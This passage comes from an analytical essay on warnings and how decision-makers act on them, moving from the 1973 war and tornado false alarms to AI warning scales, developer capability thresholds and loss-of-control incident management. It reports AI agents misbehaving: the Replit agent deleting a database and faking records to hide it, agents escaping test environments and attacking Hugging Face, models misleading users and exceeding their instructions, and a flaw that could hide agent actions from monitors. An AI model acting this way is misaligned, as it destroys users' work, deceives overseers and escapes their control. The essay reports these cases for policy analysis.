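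However, the Concept was older than the alert and would have led analysts to discount the October signs anyway. The Israeli commission of inquiry under Shimon Agranat put the Concept first among the causes of the intelligence failure. Egypt had also made its preparations look routine by calling up and releasing reservists many times that year. Grabo called the operation "a masterpiece of secret planning and deception". The alert also had some benefit, since the army used it to speed up the formation of units that fought in October.

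Even Zeira's low estimate did not rule out mobilisation. Suppose that a full mobilisation in early October would have cost $50 million and prevented $1 billion of damage, a small part of what the war cost Israel. Mobilising would then have been worthwhile if the chance of war was above 5%. Officials who heard that war was unlikely still needed to know whether the chance was 1% or 10%.

### Tests of the cry-wolf effect

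The evidence is mixed on whether false alarms make the public complacent, an effect called "warning fatigue". *Crying Wolf*, an article from the Australian research centre Bushfire CRC, describes the effect as conventional wisdom that people take for granted.

The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz published the pioneering laboratory work in *Cry Wolf* (1984). He threatened volunteers with a painful electric shock and then cancelled it. In one version, three successive warnings covered the three minutes before the shock was due, and participants could protect themselves at any time before it. Most of those who did so acted as soon as the first warning began. According to Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms*, his main finding was that warnings lost credibility with every false alarm.

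The design isolates the effect well, but volunteers in a laboratory cannot check a warning by looking outside or asking their neighbours. Breznitz also tested whether explaining the cause of a false alarm could restore credibility. In later guidance, *False Alarm and Near Miss Considerations*, Mackie (2023) writes that people who understand why a false alarm happened usually respond just as well to the next warning, but distinguishes repeated false alarms from a single one.

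The strongest evidence from outside the laboratory concerns tornadoes. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) studied American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. Using a regression model to control for other influences on casualties, they found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with more false alarms. When the false-alarm ratio was one standard deviation higher (a typical amount of variation between areas), expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher and expected injuries 14% to 32% higher.

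Deaths are a better measure than stated intentions, but Simmons and Sutter did not observe who took shelter. Areas with many false alarms may also differ in ways their model did not account for. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, Simmons argues that reducing false alarms has merit even if forecasters miss more storms or give less notice as a result.

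*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) describes an experiment that varied the rate of false alarms between groups. Participants repeatedly saw an overnight temperature forecast and advice on whether to salt a town's roads. Salting cost money, but leaving the roads untreated on a freezing night brought a large penalty. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*, 354 people took part and the cry-wolf effect was moderate.

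Very high and very low false-alarm rates both led to worse decisions, while a slightly lower rate made no significant difference. Adding the probability of freezing to the forecast improved both compliance and decisions. This supports Roulston and Smith's recommendation, at least for a simple, repeated choice.

A much larger study, Lim, Liu and Egnoto's *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019), found no harm from false alarms. The researchers ran four online surveys of 4,162 residents of the south-eastern United States in 2016 and compared the answers with five years of warning records for each respondent's county. On average, about 87% of the warnings in those counties had been false, but respondents put the figure at 39%, and their estimates did not correlate with the local record.

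The actual false-alarm ratio did not predict whether people said they had taken protective action. People who believed false alarms were common were slightly more likely to say they had acted. 58% agreed that they would be more likely to follow future warnings after a false alarm, though 44% would also be more critical of them.

These answers are weaker evidence than they look, because people may remember responding better than they did, and a survey cannot include anyone a tornado killed. Lim and colleagues also cite an earlier survey of 804 Americans, in which people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to take protective action, although those respondents also could not accurately estimate their local false-alarm ratio. People may become less responsive even if they cannot say how often the warnings have been wrong.

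False alarms may have different effects when the hazard is unfamiliar. Carnation, a small town below a dam in Washington state, had eight false alarms in four years. Nautilus reports that the first, in July 2020, announced that the dam had failed, and the roads jammed as people tried to leave. The mayor drove to the evacuation site each time the siren sounded, but he found that nobody else was coming. Yet the director of the local senior centre said the first alarm had left her organisation better prepared.

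Misses also change how people respond. In an experiment by Katharina Hembach-Stunden and colleagues, described in Nautilus, participants decided over ten simulated seasons how much to spend on protection from extreme weather. They spent less when forecasts gave many false alarms than when forecasts were accurate. When forecasts often missed extreme seasons, they spent more, whether or not there was a warning, because they stopped trusting predictions of safety.

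None of these studies tested officials deciding on a rare and very expensive response. Tornado warnings are frequent, and people soon learn whether a tornado came. A government that hears warnings of AI catastrophe may not learn for years whether they were right. It also has advisers who can ask why an earlier warning failed, which may protect it from the simplest form of the cry-wolf effect.

### When a warning prevents the event

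A warning can look like a false alarm if acting on it prevents the event. When a mobilisation deters an invasion, no attack comes to show that the warning was right. A flood still comes after people evacuate, so everyone can see that they were right to leave.

How much the absence of an event counts against a warning depends on how effective the response was. Suppose the response stops 90% of real threats. The absence of an event is then 0.9 times as likely if the threat was real as if it was not, so a prior probability of 50% that the threat was real falls only to 47%. If nobody responded and a real threat would certainly have caused harm by then, the absence of harm proves the warning wrong.

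Anyone whose prediction fails can abuse this argument by claiming to have prevented the event. One check is to look at places that did not respond. Before 2000, governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars correcting software that might misread the year. Few serious failures followed, even in countries that had done less. This suggests that some of the spending was unnecessary, though those countries may have benefited from software that others had repaired.

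### AI warnings called false

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, and declined to publish the full version. The company said people might use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others, or automate spam. It released a much smaller version at once and larger ones over the following months. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and was unsure it was right, but many headlines said the model was too dangerous to release.

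Anima Anandkumar, then Nvidia's director of machine learning research, accused OpenAI of hyping the danger and making it harder for other scientists to check the work. In August two researchers from Brown University published their own version, which they estimated would cost about $50,000 to train. OpenAI released the full model in November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

OpenAI said only that GPT-2 could be misused, and nine months without apparent misuse hardly test that claim. It did not predict that GPT-2 itself would do great harm, which would have been false. The warning was early if read as being about language models in general. By 2024 criminals and state-backed groups were using much more capable models for phishing and propaganda.

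A better criticism, based on the cost-loss rule, is that withholding GPT-2 could prevent little harm because others could build a similar model within months. The delay may still have been reasonable, since it had few other drawbacks, but it made later warnings less credible. Sceptics still cite GPT-2 when a company says a new model is dangerous.

Warnings about the 2024 elections came closer to being false alarms. That January, the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk for the next two years, and many commentators feared that AI-generated fakes would sway voters. Meta later reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers found around major elections. Twenty technology companies had promised in February to combat such fakes, so prevention may partly explain this. But their agreement was voluntary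 and did not bind everyone who could make a fake, so the result is still fair evidence against the more alarming predictions.

The open letter of March 2023 that called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4 is nearly impossible to score as a correct warning or a false alarm. Developers did not pause, and no catastrophe had followed by autumn 2026. But although the letter asked whether people should risk losing control of civilisation, it gave neither a probability nor a date.

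Sceptics see a pattern in such cases and argue that people who have repeatedly predicted disaster should lose some of their credibility. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern machine learning, has long called fears of an AI takeover premature. Others point out that companies can benefit from describing their products as dangerously powerful, and that a warning with no date can never be proved wrong.

The usual reply is that a low probability is not a prediction that the event will happen. In *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf*, a boy tells villagers there is a 5% chance of a wolf. When none appears, they call him an alarmist and decide his probabilities are wrong. If the boy's estimates are accurate, he has about a 49% chance of giving 14 independent warnings without a wolf appearing, so such a run would be very little evidence against his estimates.

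After 60 warnings with no event, however, the chance of such a record would be only about 5%, and they would have good reason to doubt him. The sceptics are therefore right that false alarms matter, but it takes many of them to discredit warnings of this kind. AI warnings have seldom included probabilities. Many also concern the same future event, so a year without a catastrophe should count once against the whole group rather than once against each warning.

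In July 2026, AI agents broke out of test environments and attacked a real company, as some researchers had feared. The incident does not confirm predictions of catastrophe, but it makes it harder to dismiss all earlier warnings about loss of control as false alarms.

A developer could make its warnings easier to judge by stating what harm it expects, how likely it thinks the harm is, and by when. In 2019, for example, OpenAI could have estimated the chance that someone would use GPT-2 in a large disinformation campaign before the end of the year. One estimate would have shown little, but a series from each company would show whether its warnings can be trusted.

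## Warning levels and the responses tied to them

A warning is easier to judge and act on if people have agreed beforehand what counts as danger. A scale of warning levels records that agreement. Its designers define each level by what someone would observe, name the person who decides when the level changes, and list who must then do what. In the lead-time condition, this shortens *C*, the time needed to decide, because people have already argued about how to respond. Publishing the criteria also makes it harder for officials to demand more evidence once a response becomes expensive.

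### The American colour scale

The United States used a colour-coded scale to warn of terrorism from 2002 to 2011. President George W. Bush created it six months after the attacks of 11 September. Its five levels were green (low), blue (guarded), yellow (elevated), orange (high) and red (severe), and each came with precautions for federal agencies. At orange, for example, agencies had to consider tighter security at public events and prepare to move staff to other sites. The system was voluntary for state governments and companies.

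Officials set the warning colour after weighing how credible and specific the intelligence was and how serious an attack would be. There was no published rule for converting these judgements into a colour, and the intelligence was secret, so outsiders could not tell whether a change of colour was justified.

The national level started at yellow, rose to orange five times by the end of 2003, and never fell to blue or green. Officials took little personal risk by leaving it at yellow, but would have taken the blame if they had lowered it just before an attack. They used red only once, in August 2006, for flights from Britain after police there uncovered a plot to bomb airliners. The level for aviation in general rose to orange at the same time and stayed there until the scale ended, so travellers learned nothing new from it for more than four years.

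The alerts were also expensive. In March 2003 American mayors estimated that cities were spending about $70 million a week on extra security. Most people had no specific task at any alert level. When officials suggested in February 2003 that households keep plastic sheeting and duct tape, people rushed to buy them.

A review panel found in 2009 that the public had little confidence in the scale, although it was more useful to the police and other agencies. In April 2011 the Department of Homeland Security replaced it with alerts about particular threats. Each alert includes advice on what to do and an expiry date, so it lapses unless someone decides to extend it.

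### IST's scale for loss of control

IST's report on loss of control includes a warning scale as well as its seven indicators. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues modelled the scale on Britain's terrorism threat levels, the DEFCON scale of American military readiness and the World Health Organization's pandemic phases. The pandemic phases are a doubtful model because they measured how far a virus had spread and ignored how ill it made people, so the 2009 swine flu reached the top phase although most cases were mild. The organisation later replaced the phases.

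The table condenses IST's criteria. "Production" means ordinary use, as opposed to research and testing.

| Level | Criteria |
|---|---|
| 0, baseline (white) | No indications in research, testing or production |
| 1, low (green) | Indications only in research or controlled evaluations |
| 2, medium (yellow) | Several research findings on the same indicator, or isolated production incidents; behaviour in production is sporadic |
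| 3, high (orange) | Several production incidents with a consistent pattern; two or more indicators in the same system or context; or indicators that become more frequent, sophisticated or coordinated |
| 4, severe (red) | Widespread production incidents; three or more indicators in a single case; evidence of strategic concealment; measurable harm; and/or systems that can operate outside their intended limits and actively undermine safety mechanisms |
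| 5, emergency (black) | Control mechanisms fundamentally compromised, corrective measures ineffective and harm at scale; and/or a system that has successfully pursued misaligned aims by itself, with cascading effects on connected systems or critical infrastructure |

In an interview published by the Institute for Security and Technology, Verma said the levels should help policymakers recognise when to pause and intervene. She said the step from Level 3 to Level 4 depends on whether people can still reverse the problem.

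IST's scale defines levels of danger but does not assign anyone to set the level or attach an action to any level, though IST plans to publish mitigation strategies later. It also has no rule for lowering the level. Level 0 was already unattainable when IST published the scale, because laboratories had produced many indications, so it has the same problem as green on the terrorism scale. IST does not specify whether a level describes one AI system, one company or the whole field.

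IST takes no position on the current level, which it considers beyond the scope of its research. This is reasonable for a first proposal, but it means IST never shows how to apply the criteria. One of its own cases can be used to test them.

### The Replit incident

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's AI agent, which writes and runs software from plain-language instructions. According to IST, he had repeatedly told the agent to change nothing, but it deleted his live database. It then created more than 4,000 fake user records to hide the deletion. It also claimed that nobody could restore the data, but Lemkin did.

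IST calls the Replit agent incident isolated and quickly contained, but finds that the agent used deception as a strategy, tried to prevent people from intervening and showed a rudimentary form of self-preservation. After describing a second case, in which GPT-4 deceived a hired worker, IST concludes that the behaviour points to deception, self-preserving behaviour and scheming. This conclusion may refer to both cases, but IST's description of the Replit agent alone covers all three indicators.

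On a literal reading, three indicators in a single case meet a Level 4 criterion. The incident also involved apparent concealment and measurable harm, two other elements of that criterion, and lacked only widespread incidents. But an isolated production incident belongs at Level 2, and two indicators in one system are enough for Level 3. By Verma's test of reversibility, the case falls short of Level 4 because Lemkin recovered his data.

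IST separates the four conditions for Level 4 with semicolons and does not say whether one is enough or all must hold. If one is enough, any AI error that does measurable harm counts as "severe". If all must hold, even a very serious case of concealment cannot raise the level to 4 until such incidents are widespread.

The overlap between the three indicators is a larger problem. By IST's definitions, an agent that covers up one mistake can satisfy all three. Counting them separately would then treat one piece of evidence as three, like counting several reports of one troop train as several trains.

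The evidence of intent is also weaker than IST suggests. The agent may not have known how to restore the data, and so claimed it was lost. Before Lemkin reported the deletion, he had already complained in posts that the agent had made up data to cover up bugs, so some of the fabrication may have had nothing to do with hiding the deletion.

The criteria would work better if they graded individual incidents separately from the state of the whole field. Each incident could get a severity grade based on the harm it caused and how hard it was to stop. The warning level for the field could then depend on the rate of incidents of each grade per million tasks, so that level could fall as well as rise.

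A scale that separates testing from production also has no obvious place for an incident that starts in a test and causes harm outside it. The attack on Hugging Face began in a controlled evaluation, which suggests Level 1, but it harmed an outside company.

### Capability thresholds at OpenAI and Anthropic

AI developers base their capability thresholds on what a model could do, whether or not it has done any harm, and decide in advance which safeguards each threshold requires. OpenAI calls its two thresholds High and Critical. Anthropic has two for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2, and another for the automation of AI research.

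| Threshold | Ability | What it triggers | Status by the end of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: High | Could amplify existing routes to severe harm | Safeguards before release | Biology: applied from July 2025. Cyber: applied from February 2026 |
| OpenAI: Critical | Could open new routes to severe harm | Safeguards during development as well | Cyber: declared for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 |
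| Anthropic: CB-1 | Could help people with basic technical training to make known weapons | Filters for dangerous requests and tighter security for the model's files | Equivalent safeguards applied from May 2025 |
| Anthropic: CB-2 | Could help to create novel weapons with catastrophic potential | Protection against more expert and better-funded users | Judged not reached by Mythos 5 in June 2026 |
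| Anthropic: automated research | Could replace its researchers, or AI doubles the pace of progress | Closer monitoring, alignment assessments and risk reports | Declared met on 10 November 2026 |

Most of these designations began as precautions. Anthropic introduced the stronger biological safeguards with Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had the dangerous ability. OpenAI used similar reasoning when it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High for cyber. This is consistent with the cost-loss rule, since filtering requests is a small burden compared with the damage from a successful attack. Under this approach, a company can apply a threshold's safeguards without showing that the model has crossed it.

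OpenAI moved Astra to Critical in less than a month. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the level, on 1 September it declared that Astra had, and two days later it began releasing the model. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and only a small group of testers can use the model's full abilities. At Critical, OpenAI therefore restricted access but still launched the model. It had time to prepare because it announced the possibility before it was sure.

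The line between CB-1 and CB-2 depends on whether a weapon is novel. In June Anthropic said that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that the model had not reached CB-2. Both statements can be true, though outsiders can do little to check the CB-2 judgment, because publishing the full evidence could help an attacker.

Anthropic has published more about how well its safeguards resist attack. In February it set a goal of finding ways around its chemical and biological filters at least as well as all the participants in its reward programme for outside testers. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it reached the goal in October, almost three months early, using an automated system that it compared with outside testing of its biological filters. A dated goal with a stated comparison is much easier to check than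 a claim that safeguards are adequate, although Anthropic did the checking itself.

### The automated research threshold

Anthropic's research threshold is the closest to strategic warning, because faster research shortens the time available to respond to everything else. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the threshold is met if a model can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the company observes or expects as much progress in one year as it would otherwise make in two. The second route also requires that automation plausibly account for a substantial part of the change and that continuing the trend seem likely to produce even greater acceleration.

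Anthropic declared the threshold met while it was selling shares to the public, and its filings show how its position changed:

- On 26 October it warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards.
- On 2 November it added that this had already happened in the past. It also said that it might "imminently meet" the threshold.
- On 10 November it said that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

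A day before the last filing, Anthropic published its assessment that its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. As Zinner points out, the two statements are compatible because the assessment concerns a single model, while the filing concerns the company's future research. Companies also have a legal reason to disclose risks early in a prospectus, so the filing may be more cautious than a press release would have been.

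The outside evidence comes from METR, which spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data. It estimated that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Anthropic's employees thought the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, so a survey of productivity would be a very misleading measure of progress.

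An estimate of 1.9 is just below the threshold of 2, but the interval extends well above and below it, so the measurement cannot show whether Anthropic has crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed this early-warning threshold. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's private figures. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards "not crossed" for that date. Ajeya Cotra of METR, in a post quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, read the November findings as showing that the threshold had been crossed.

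If Anthropic crossed the threshold by 15 July, the declaration came almost four months late. At twice the usual pace, AI would have made about eight months of ordinary progress in that time. This is a good reason to let expectations count, as Anthropic's policy does, because benchmark scores appear only after the research behind them is finished.

However, outsiders cannot check an expectation. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the company, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check but argued that publishing the details could help other developers go faster. The colour scale also relied on secret evidence,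 but here an independent group has at least seen the evidence. That access matters, since METR (2026) had found in May that Anthropic's previous report on this risk did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small, poorly designed staff survey.

Meeting the threshold does not require Anthropic to stop. Zinner describes a plan to record critical development work and use AI to search the records for threats from staff and AI systems. The policy also recommends more demanding measures for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone. On 10 November the company was still "evaluating the implications" of its declaration, so it had not decided all of its responses in advance.

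### Pledges and pauses under commercial pressure

Anthropic's original 2023 policy included a pledge to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reproduces a list of criticisms by the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin that includes this change. OpenAI's framework also allows the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards.

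Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defends the underlying position in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He calls a full pause infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He also thinks a company can do more to pull others towards better safety practices when it is ahead, though he acknowledges that staying ahead also speeds up the field.

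The argument has some force, since a pause by one company does not remove the danger from the others. But a pledge that applies only to a company with a comfortable lead fails in a close race, when companies are most tempted to cut corners and a fixed rule would be most useful.

Both companies nevertheless stopped or delayed work later in 2026.

| When | What the company stopped or delayed | What prompted it | How long |
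|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI: training for deployment, and its largest planned run | An unreleased model escaped its test environment | Two weeks for the former; the large run resumed on 28 August |
| August | Anthropic: outside cyber evaluations and riskier training environments | Its models had broken into real organisations during tests | Several weeks |
| September | OpenAI: training and internal use of its most capable models | A research model gained limited internet access | 11 days |
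| September | OpenAI: the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model failed internal safety tests | No new date |
| November | Anthropic: the first stage of training its next model | No incident, according to Amodei | At least six weeks |

Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that OpenAI also moved resources to safety during the August pause. That did not prevent the September incident. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI then had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted environments, and they found previously unknown flaws that let them reach the internet. The company fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October.

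The pause therefore produced repairs, but OpenAI alone decided when they were sufficient. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had found further weaknesses, including one that could have let agents keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two groups it had patched everything affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the groups had not verified the fixes by 22 October.

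OpenAI's decision to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence that safety can outweigh commercial interest. The model wrote better than its predecessor and handled complex jobs alone, and OpenAI had planned to release it in October. But it sometimes misled users about what it had done, carried on without asking, and used outside tools when this could be risky, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted*. Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare* notes that OpenAI confirmed the cancellation shortly before its annual developer conference, which was an awkward time to lose a new product.

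Even so, OpenAI gave up an upgrade while GPT-6 Astra stayed on sale, and it hopes to reuse the underlying model. An agent that exceeds its instructions is also a bad product, so safety and commercial interests partly aligned. Outsiders cannot tell how far the model fell short because the reports don't include a pass mark.

Anthropic's November delay came within three weeks of its declaration about automated research, though the plans Zinner lists from the policy do not include a delay. In The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, Amodei says the company used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones, though Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days.

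METR found that Anthropic had finished training three internal models between July and October, or about one every six weeks. If each model helps build the next, a 14-day wait would lengthen that cycle by at most a third, while a 60-day wait could more than double it. The real effect would be smaller because work can continue with the older model during the wait.

Companies chose all these measures case by case, and none began because a model had crossed a published threshold that required a halt. The measures show that leading developers will sometimes accept delays of days or weeks. Nobody has yet seen whether a developer would obey a rule to stop for a year while a competitor continued.

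### RAND's proposals and the tasks without an owner

In July 2025, a year before the attack on Hugging Face, RAND published proposals for handling loss-of-control incidents. They cover three stages.

For detection, governments and developers would agree on a definition of loss of control and criteria for recognising it. Researchers would develop standard tests, and governments would track computing resources. For escalation, developers would write clear procedures and rehearse them, while governments would consider mandatory reporting and protection for employees who disclose risks. For containment, developers would prepare fast, flexible measures, because ordinary tools such as firewalls and malware detection might not be enough.

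RAND's most important finding was that there was no clear threshold for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. IST's scale could have supplied one, but it isn't tied to any responses. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) comes closer. It matches three severity classes to different scenarios to guide proportionate action, but it is still a proposal that no government has to follow.

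Reporting has progressed further. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. The 15-day limit is useful for learning from incidents but too long for containing them, since the agents needed only two days to break into Hugging Face and leave.

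Authority to act is less clear. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) found in a report on American preparedness that the federal AI Action Plan left open questions about who would have the authority to carry it out. China's written plans go further. It classifies AI security incidents alongside natural disasters, and a national standards committee issued an emergency-response guide for generative AI services in September 2025, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). The guide shows that someone has thought about the division of labour, but it doesn't show that the arrangement would work.

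The table applies RAND's three stages to the United States, with recovery added. The entries are judgements based on the events of 2026.

| Task | Who can do it now | What remains unassigned |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the first signs | The developer, from its own logs | Who checks that the developer is looking |
| Declare an emergency | Each developer, for its own models | Which official decides for the country, and by what criteria |
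| Stop the system | The developer or the cloud provider that runs it | Who can order a stop if they refuse, or if copies run elsewhere |
| Tell the victims | The developer, once it knows | Who does it when nobody has identified the system's owner |
| Allow work to resume | The developer | Who verifies the repairs first |

The gaps matter most when an incident involves more than one company. Hugging Face could investigate the intrusion on its own systems but could not switch off agents that ran at OpenAI. At first, OpenAI did not know the agents were its own. By late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents. An official with the power to stop such agents would also have needed a way to find out whose they were.

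## Why decision-makers heed or ignore warnings

An official who can stop an AI system will do so only if someone convinces him that he should. Receptivity, a decision-maker's readiness to believe a warning and act on it, can differ greatly between people who have seen the same evidence. Dahl thought it explained much of the difference between Pearl Harbor, where the US was surprised, and Midway, where it was not.

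Grabo held analysts partly responsible when officials ignored a warning, because analysts must convey their conclusion as well as the facts. She also saw that policy affects analysis. Once a government has committed itself to better relations with an adversary, analysts find it harder to say that the adversary is about to attack.

Richard Betts, an American political scientist, put more of the blame on leaders. In *Surprise Despite Warning* (1980), he argued that sudden attacks usually succeed even though the victim had evidence that one was coming. Such attacks tend to follow long periods of tension, when leaders already know that war is possible. Leaders often fail to respond adequately because they doubt the evidence, wait for more of it, or fear that mobilising will provoke the enemy.

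In 1941, Stalin received many warnings that Germany would attack, including one from Churchill, but he forbade his commanders to take steps that might provoke Hitler. He suspected that Britain wanted to draw him into the war. Churchill did have an interest in the Soviet Union fighting Germany, but his warning was correct.

Betts's argument is convincing for the attacks he studied. But he studied only attacks that happened, so his cases cannot show how often leaders hesitated and turned out to be right.

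### Degrees of success

If analysts foresee an attack and a minister ignores them, calling the whole episode an intelligence failure is misleading and may lead a government to reorganise its agencies when the minister was at fault. *Beyond the binary* (Ikani, 2025) therefore replaces the choice between success and failure with five grades, and applies them separately to the analysis, its communication and its political reception. The table summarises the criteria.

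| Grade | Analysis | Communication | Political reception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full success | Accurate | Reaches decision-makers effectively | They accept it, consider action and have time to avert or reduce the harm |
| Near success | Nearly complete, with minor errors | Minor delays | They mostly understand it and still have effective options |
| Moderate success or failure | Incomplete or partly wrong | Delays or confusion narrow the options | Bias or missing detail limits the response, but some action follows |
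| Significant failure | Inaccurate or vague | Too late for the full range of options | Competing interests or unclear responsibilities allow only limited action |
| Complete failure | No meaningful warning in time | Does not reach decision-makers in time to act | They do not understand it, have no options or cannot agree |

Ikani applied the scheme to British warnings about COVID-19, American warnings about Russian interference in the 2016 election, and the European Union's warnings before Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. She used 23 public records, including official inquiries and leaked documents, and found that performance often varied considerably across the three dimensions.

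The dimensions can also conflict. Analysts who simplify a finding to win a minister's attention may make it less accurate, and getting a warning to senior officials faster leaves less time to check the evidence.

A warning can receive the highest grade even if the harm still occurs. It can also count as a political success when officials reject it, if they consider it seriously and reject it on its merits. This standard is fair to officials, who cannot act on every warning. But it requires an outsider to judge why they rejected the warning, and a minister who rejects one for political reasons will usually give a substantive reason instead.

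### What makes a warning persuasive

Christoph Meyer, who studies European foreign policy at King's College London, and his co-authors Chiara De Franco and Florian Otto treat warning as an attempt to persuade. In *Warning about War* (2020), they challenge accounts that blame most failures on leaders' lack of political will. A leader may have good reason to doubt a warning, and the person giving it may have presented it badly. Whether it persuades depends largely on four things:

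- The source needs a record of being right and no obvious motive to exaggerate. Officials also listen more readily to people they know.
- The message has to say what may happen, how likely it is, and what the recipient could do about it.
- The recipient already has beliefs and priorities. A warning that contradicts them needs stronger evidence than one that fits.
- The cost of acting matters even to a recipient who believes the warning. Mobilising an army is expensive, and so is offending an ally or admitting that a policy has failed.

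The evidence comes from detailed case studies. *An analytical framework for postmortems of European foreign policy* (Ikani, Guttmann and Meyer, 2020) lists six from two connected projects, ranging from Rwanda in 1994 to the rise of Islamic State in 2014, with more than 170 interviews over 11 years. Such studies are good at showing how a particular warning was passed on, but weaker at measuring how much each factor mattered, because interviewees already knew what had happened and may have wanted to defend their part in it.

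Ikani and colleagues also describe how the recipients of warnings differ between political systems. An American president has enough authority over foreign policy to act on a warning quickly. In the European Union, coalition governments and 27 member states may all have to agree, so a warning has to persuade many people with different priorities. The American system is faster when the president believes the warning, but if he doesn't, his officials have little room to act on it themselves.

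### Ukraine in 2022

The United States began warning its allies in the autumn of 2021 that Russia might invade Ukraine. In early November, President Biden sent CIA director William Burns to Moscow to tell the Russians that the United States knew of their preparations. In early December, American officials told The Washington Post that Russia was planning an offensive with up to 175,000 troops. In February, they publicly accused Russia of planning to film a fake attack as a pretext for war. On 18 February, Biden said he was convinced that President Putin had decided to invade. Russian forces crossed the border six days later.

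The French and German governments remained unconvinced. The head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in Kyiv when the invasion began and had to make a long journey overland to leave. Ikani attributes much of the disbelief to earlier American errors. The United States had gone to war in 2003 over Iraqi weapons that did not exist, and the fall of Kabul in August 2021 had surprised it. Both the false alarm and the miss made American intelligence less believable. A French insider said that his government did not consider it "a naturally reliable source" and thought it prone to political manipulation.

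The doubters also had a substantive argument. General Thierry Burkhard, the chief of the French defence staff, told Le Monde in March 2022 that French intelligence had expected the conquest of Ukraine to have a monstrous cost and thought Russia had other options. The French were right about the cost but inferred too much from it about whether Russia would invade. Israeli analysts had made the same mistake about Egypt in 1973.

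In January 2022, President Zelensky complained publicly that talk of imminent war was causing panic and damaging Ukraine's economy. He told The Washington Post that August that open warnings would have cost the country $7 billion a month from October 2021. At that rate, four months of warnings would have cost about $28 billion before anyone knew whether Russia would attack. He was defending his own decision, so the figure may be high, but the economic cost was real. Ukraine called up reservists only in the last days before the invasion.

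Although the warning did not stop the invasion, it gave Western governments time to prepare sanctions, which they imposed within days, and to send anti-tank missiles before the fighting started. It also made the Russian pretexts less believable, although nobody can say how many people would otherwise have accepted them.

Ikani counts the American case as a success because the warnings described in detail what later happened and the Biden administration fully accepted them. The political response in Paris and Berlin would rate much lower by her criteria. American officials made a large analytical error, however, in expecting Kyiv to fall quickly, which may have made some of them reluctant to send heavier weapons to an army they thought would soon lose.

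### What officials know about AI

Before IST wrote its list of loss-of-control indicators, members of its working group suspected that policymakers did not know what "loss of control" meant. IST tested this with two tabletop exercises, in which participants play officials in an invented crisis. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues wrote in their February report that the exercises showed a "very real knowledge and perception gap" about the consequences.

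The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes an exercise in Washington on 8 April 2025. Participants played the CIA, the State Department, the Chinese government and others. They received ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at an AI company, then signs of foreign interference and weaknesses in infrastructure, as well as hints that China might have developed artificial general intelligence. The teams had to decide what to believe and how to respond before they could verify the intelligence. One participant, Peter Huang, said afterwards that there was "no plan, no manual" for any of these events, and he doubted that anyone could write a comprehensive one.

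The exercise probably gave a realistic sense of confusion, but it is weak evidence about how government would respond. Its participants were attending a technology symposium and were not a sample of officials, and IST published no scores. The scenario also combined loss of control with a Chinese breakthrough, so either one may have caused the participants' difficulties.

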